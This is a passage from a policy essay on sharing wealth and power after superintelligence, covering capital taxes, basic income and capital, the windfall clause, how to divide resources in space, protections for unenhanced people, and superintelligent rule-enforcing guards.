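One of their standards is universal benefit, which means that everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the reward. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would die with everyone else if superintelligence went badly enough wrong, so fairness requires giving her something if it goes right. They also argue from self-interest. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, and most people prefer a sure share to a small chance of everything, so they would gain by agreeing to share in advance, much as they gain from insurance. This argument has weakened since 2016, because a few American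 and Chinese companies are now far ahead, and those who expect to win have less reason to insure themselves against losing.

Another standard is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. It means that society does any good thing that would cost a tiny fraction of its wealth and meet little objection except to its cost. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that once the world economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would give everyone $40,000 a year. Whether an extremely rich state gave away 0.1% or 10% might hardly matter, as long as it gave something. They therefore think that ruling out zero is more important than raising average generosity. The dictator-game experiments support this view, since more than a third of participants gave nothing.

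The last standard is continuity. Change should be orderly enough for contracts and safety nets to survive, and wealth and power should not become concentrated among a few people or be redistributed at random. Continuity also protects people who are already rich, so a heavy tax on capital would serve universal benefit but weaken continuity somewhat.

Bostrom and colleagues apply similar reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of running their own lives than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives, so any arrangement should guarantee them at least control over their own lives. This guarantee is modest, because someone can control her own home and still have no say over the law.

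### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become extremely concentrated once machines do the work. Their main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, which would probably have to be very heavy. If one family reinvested 90% of a 30% return and another reinvested only half, a government would have to take about 9% of the first family's wealth every year just to stop the gap from widening. In October 2025, France's National Assembly rejected a 2% annual tax on fortunes above €100 million.

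The tax would also have to cover nearly the whole world, because capital can leave. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. He can put all his new investment in the other country without moving any machines. If capital earns 5% a year, he will have twice as much there after about a decade. If it earns 100%, that takes a year at most. Investors today have to invest where the skilled workers are, but robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space, which no country governs.

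Governments have beaten tax havens before. The United States got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy by threatening uncooperative foreign banks, in a 2010 law, with a 30% tax on payments from America. But a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Recent tax negotiations are not encouraging. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate, which is the closest thing to a global capital tax. The G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies from the main provisions, and the wider group accepted this in January 2026. The United States, which has the most valuable AI companies, therefore had enough influence to win an exemption for its companies.

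Such a tax would also slow growth. In an economy where machines build more machines, less saving means permanently slower growth, which is not true to the same extent today. Trammell and Patel consider several alternatives:

- A flat tax on spending, shared out equally, would not discourage saving. It would let ownership go on concentrating, however.
- An inheritance tax would discourage saving less than a tax on the living, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. It would raise little if the rich stopped dying.
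- A tax on land and other natural resources would not drive them abroad. But resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what the tax can raise.
- A minimum spending rate would stop the thriftiest rich people from outgrowing everyone else, but it works much like a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

The resource tax looks more useful for preventing poverty than for preventing inequality. After 50- to 75-fold growth, that 5% could pay for the whole $40,000 income in Bostrom and colleagues' example if resources kept their share and governments took nearly all of it.

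Trammell and Patel point out that redistribution should become easier in one way, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work. That helps only while voters control the government. Officials would have to keep collecting all these taxes and passing the money on, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could keep it, as some oil states have.

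### Giving people an income or a share

A basic income gives everyone the same regular payment. A negative income tax pays people who earn little and reduces the payment as they earn more. In Patel's June interview, Alex Imas says that a negative income tax could provide an income floor as soon as it became law. But he worries that people who depend on a cheque would be at the mercy of whoever was in power.

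He sees universal basic capital as safer in this respect, because people would own shares outright. But the shares might take years to pay much, and somebody has to choose them. Patel asks what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and some unknown robotics company took over. Trammell would have the government use a broad tax to buy shares and hand them out, which is fairer than seizing one well-known company. Imas expects countries to end up with several schemes at once, which seems sensible because cheques work sooner and shares are harder to take back.

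The United States has a very small version of universal capital. Under a July 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents open one. The money goes into American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. If the shares became 100 times as valuable, the child would have $100,000. The scheme gives nothing to people born earlier or to anyone outside America.

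A public wealth fund, like the one OpenAI proposed in April 2026, holds the shares for everyone and can pay out some of the income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's highest court upheld the cut in 2017. Alaskans could vote, and most didn't need the dividend to live on. People who had lost their influence might lose their payments entirely, even if a similar fund stayed intact.

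Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, includes a "citizen's dividend". In Astral Codex Ten's account, this rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 because the plan ties it to the production of computing power. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, gives $45,000 in 2032, so the figures are best treated as illustrations. The link to computing power is useful because a fixed payment would soon be a trivial fraction of the economy, and people would have to keep asking for increases after they had lost the power to insist on them.

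Any per-person payment also needs a rule about who counts as a person. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, and that the system would collapse if every copy got a full payment. Governments could limit copying or make parents and creators set aside enough money for each new mind, though either rule would restrict a freedom that people now take for granted.

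Bostrom has also proposed, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, that investors worldwide should be able to buy shares in the companies building the most advanced AI. The plan would require little new law and would give many countries a stake in the companies' success. But people with no savings can't buy shares, and one reader objected that the plan would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors. The reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and by the time of the comment the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

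### A promise made before the profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise an AI company would sign to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. In their illustrative version, the company would give away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

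If world output were $120 trillion and one company made a profit of $6 trillion, or 5% of that output, it would owe about $970 billion under the clause. That is 16% of its profit, or roughly $120 for each person in the world. The clause would therefore do little for most people until the company or the world economy was far larger.

A company gives up almost nothing by signing early, since it probably won't make enough profit to trigger the payments, and it may gain a better reputation. For the same reason, signing is weak evidence of what it would do later. It could avoid the payments without breaking its commitment by reinvesting its income so that it never reported a large profit. The closest real example was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI dropped in 2025. A contract that outsiders could enforce would have been harder to drop, but it would work only while courts could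 still make the company comply.

### The dispute over the galaxies

Plan A's story ends with superintelligence in 2040, and an epilogue describes how people then divide up space. Everyone gets a claim on resources in space and can sell that claim. By rough estimates, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or two or three for each person alive. The team moved this out of the main text because they feared Washington policymakers would find galaxy auctions too weird, according to Astral Codex Ten.

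*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the rich would buy up the claims and stay ahead forever. The critic would be grateful for Plan A's future and thinks that at least 95% of likely futures are worse, but argues that inequality would affect lifespan as well as luxury. Minds would need energy and matter to keep running, so someone with 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. People who expected the distribution of wealth to freeze when superintelligence arrived would also have a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand, and to oppose any safety measure that delayed their gains.

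The critic's main evidence comes from Russia. In 1992 the government began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few men controlled much of the country's industry.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts this could happen with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, each would cost about $25,000, and buying most of them would take most of the world's wealth. But buyers could spread their purchases over time, and the price would fall if many people wanted to sell.

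The comparison with Russia is weaker for a different reason. Russians sold their vouchers in a year when prices rose about 26-fold and many families urgently needed cash. People receiving Plan A's dividend would have no such need. If the dividend failed, they would be in a similar position, so the claims depend on a second safeguard, the dividend, to keep their owners from having to sell.

The critic suggests making the claims impossible to sell, lease for long periods or borrow against. American law already treats Social Security benefits similarly, and most countries ban the sale of organs. Such a ban would prevent a few buyers from collecting everyone's claims, but it would also prevent trades that help both sides. Someone who cared nothing for distant galaxies couldn't exchange her claim to them for better medical care now, even if she would die without it. Someone would also have to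 enforce the ban against secret deals.

The other suggestion is to divide space in stages. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first, then the next 1,000, using some contest or civic process that they could improve each time. Plan A's own supplement discusses a similar scheme that would allocate 10% of resources now, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. Commenters noticed that people could clone themselves to win more in later rounds. The critic would count clones as one person.

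Staged allocation fits the advice in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* to delay decisions about space and make new global institutions explicitly temporary. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American member a majority of the votes. Permanent agreements in force from 1973 capped any member's votes at 40%. The revision worked out well for smaller countries partly because the United States wanted them as partners and customers.

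People without bargaining power could not expect the same result. Dividing everything now would secure their claims while they still had some influence, but it would make any mistakes permanent. Waiting would leave time to correct mistakes, but whoever was powerful by then might keep whatever had not been divided. The safest approach may be to give everyone a large initial share that others can't buy or take, and divide only the remainder later.

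A member of the AI Futures Project said, in reply to questions about the epilogue, that people should mostly leave such problems to aligned AI. Others think property claims won't survive superintelligence, as *On Owning Galaxies* argues. If they don't, it makes little difference whether anyone can sell them.

### Protecting people who stay unenhanced

The UN's 2006 disability convention is an existing model for equal legal status regardless of ability. It gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else, and more than 180 countries have joined it, though the United States has not ratified it. Equal status costs little, but many member countries still let courts appoint guardians to make decisions for adults with severe intellectual disabilities. Enhanced lawmakers might come to think ordinary people need guardians too.

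Equal rights would also protect people less if they could be persuaded to give them up. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could get almost any human to accept almost any deal. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the agreement. This would protect people against fraud, but it would also treat adults somewhat like children and give the guardian's designers great influence over them.

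Governments could subsidise enhancement so that everyone could have it. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology, under which governments should keep the technology affordable and accessible. Universal access would be expensive at first, and it would increase the pressure on people who didn't want enhancement to accept it.

Limits on enhancement would protect unenhanced people better. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention bans deliberate changes to the genes that people pass on to their descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it, but Britain and Germany have not, and people can travel to countries with looser rules. A strict ban could also lead to deaths if it stopped parents from preventing an inherited disease in their children. Limits would be easiest to defend for changes that gave someone a large advantage over others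 but did little for health.

A right to remain unenhanced could mean freedom from compulsion or freedom from any disadvantage. Freedom from compulsion is fairly easy to provide. A 2008 American law bars employers from requiring genetic tests or using the results in hiring, and a similar law could bar them from demanding brain implants. Freedom from any disadvantage is much harder to provide, because employers and voters could still prefer enhanced people for doing better work. Governments would have to reserve jobs and offices for the unenhanced, or pay them the difference in earnings, and everyone else would bear the cost.

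One commenter on the galaxies essay expects enhanced people to be good stewards and asks what anyone is supposed to do about those who "stay baseline for a million years". It's a fair question, but stewardship would leave the unenhanced dependent on the goodwill of the enhanced.

### What could keep these promises in force

Astral Codex Ten expects less redistribution after the singularity, because democracies redistribute partly out of self-interest, not just goodwill. Trammell and Patel suggest that people may have power because they can cause destruction, even if the economy doesn't need them. They compare widely shared power to exercise, which people once got from work and now get from the gym. Societies might similarly find a deliberate way to keep power widely shared.

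Kulveit replied that biological weapons, one of their examples, threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared such weapons would also have a reason to keep its population small or confined. His objection is convincing, and this kind of leverage would endanger the people it was meant to protect.

Ownership might last longer than welfare payments if the powerful needed the same laws as everyone else. A government can reduce welfare payments without alarming billionaires, but if it confiscated small shareholdings, large shareholders would worry that they were next. Small shareholders would lose that protection if the state could seize property from the weak alone. Mowshowitz points out that forecasts of ever-growing fortunes rest on an unstated assumption that property claims will be respected indefinitely and at any scale.

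Some legal scholars would extend this common interest to machines by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. The machines could then gain more from trade than from conflict, and would have a reason to preserve laws that also protect people. But people might have little to trade, and the machines could end up owning almost everything. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would instead bar AI from owning property, which would keep ownership with humans for as long as they could enforce the ban.

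Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to secure epsilon-magnanimity. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future. This is a governance safeguard, but it works only if at least one of those actors cares about ordinary people or if ordinary people are among them. Alternatively, one extremely powerful actor could be generous, which depends on that actor's motives.

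Machines could also enforce safeguards. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from Plan A's supplement, in which every spacecraft leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard. The guard would be strong enough to overrule everyone in the new colony but would enforce only a short list of rules, such as respect for property and a ban on creating suffering on a vast scale. A similar guard on Earth could protect people's income or legal rights even if they had nothing to offer in return. Of the designs here, only this one would do that without depending on what powerful people wanted.

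The idea has severe drawbacks. A bad rule could last forever, a flaw shared by every guard could be disastrous, and the guards would have to watch much of what people do. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules.

Somebody would also have to write those rules. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* criticizes Plan A for letting a majority of nations decide which AI training is unsafe, with their votes "weighted by bargaining clout". If nations settled the guards' rules in the same way, people who had lost their bargaining power would have little influence over them. They would need to have written their protections into the rules beforehand and made them very hard to remove. Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the rules, but the same procedure could be used to remove the protections.
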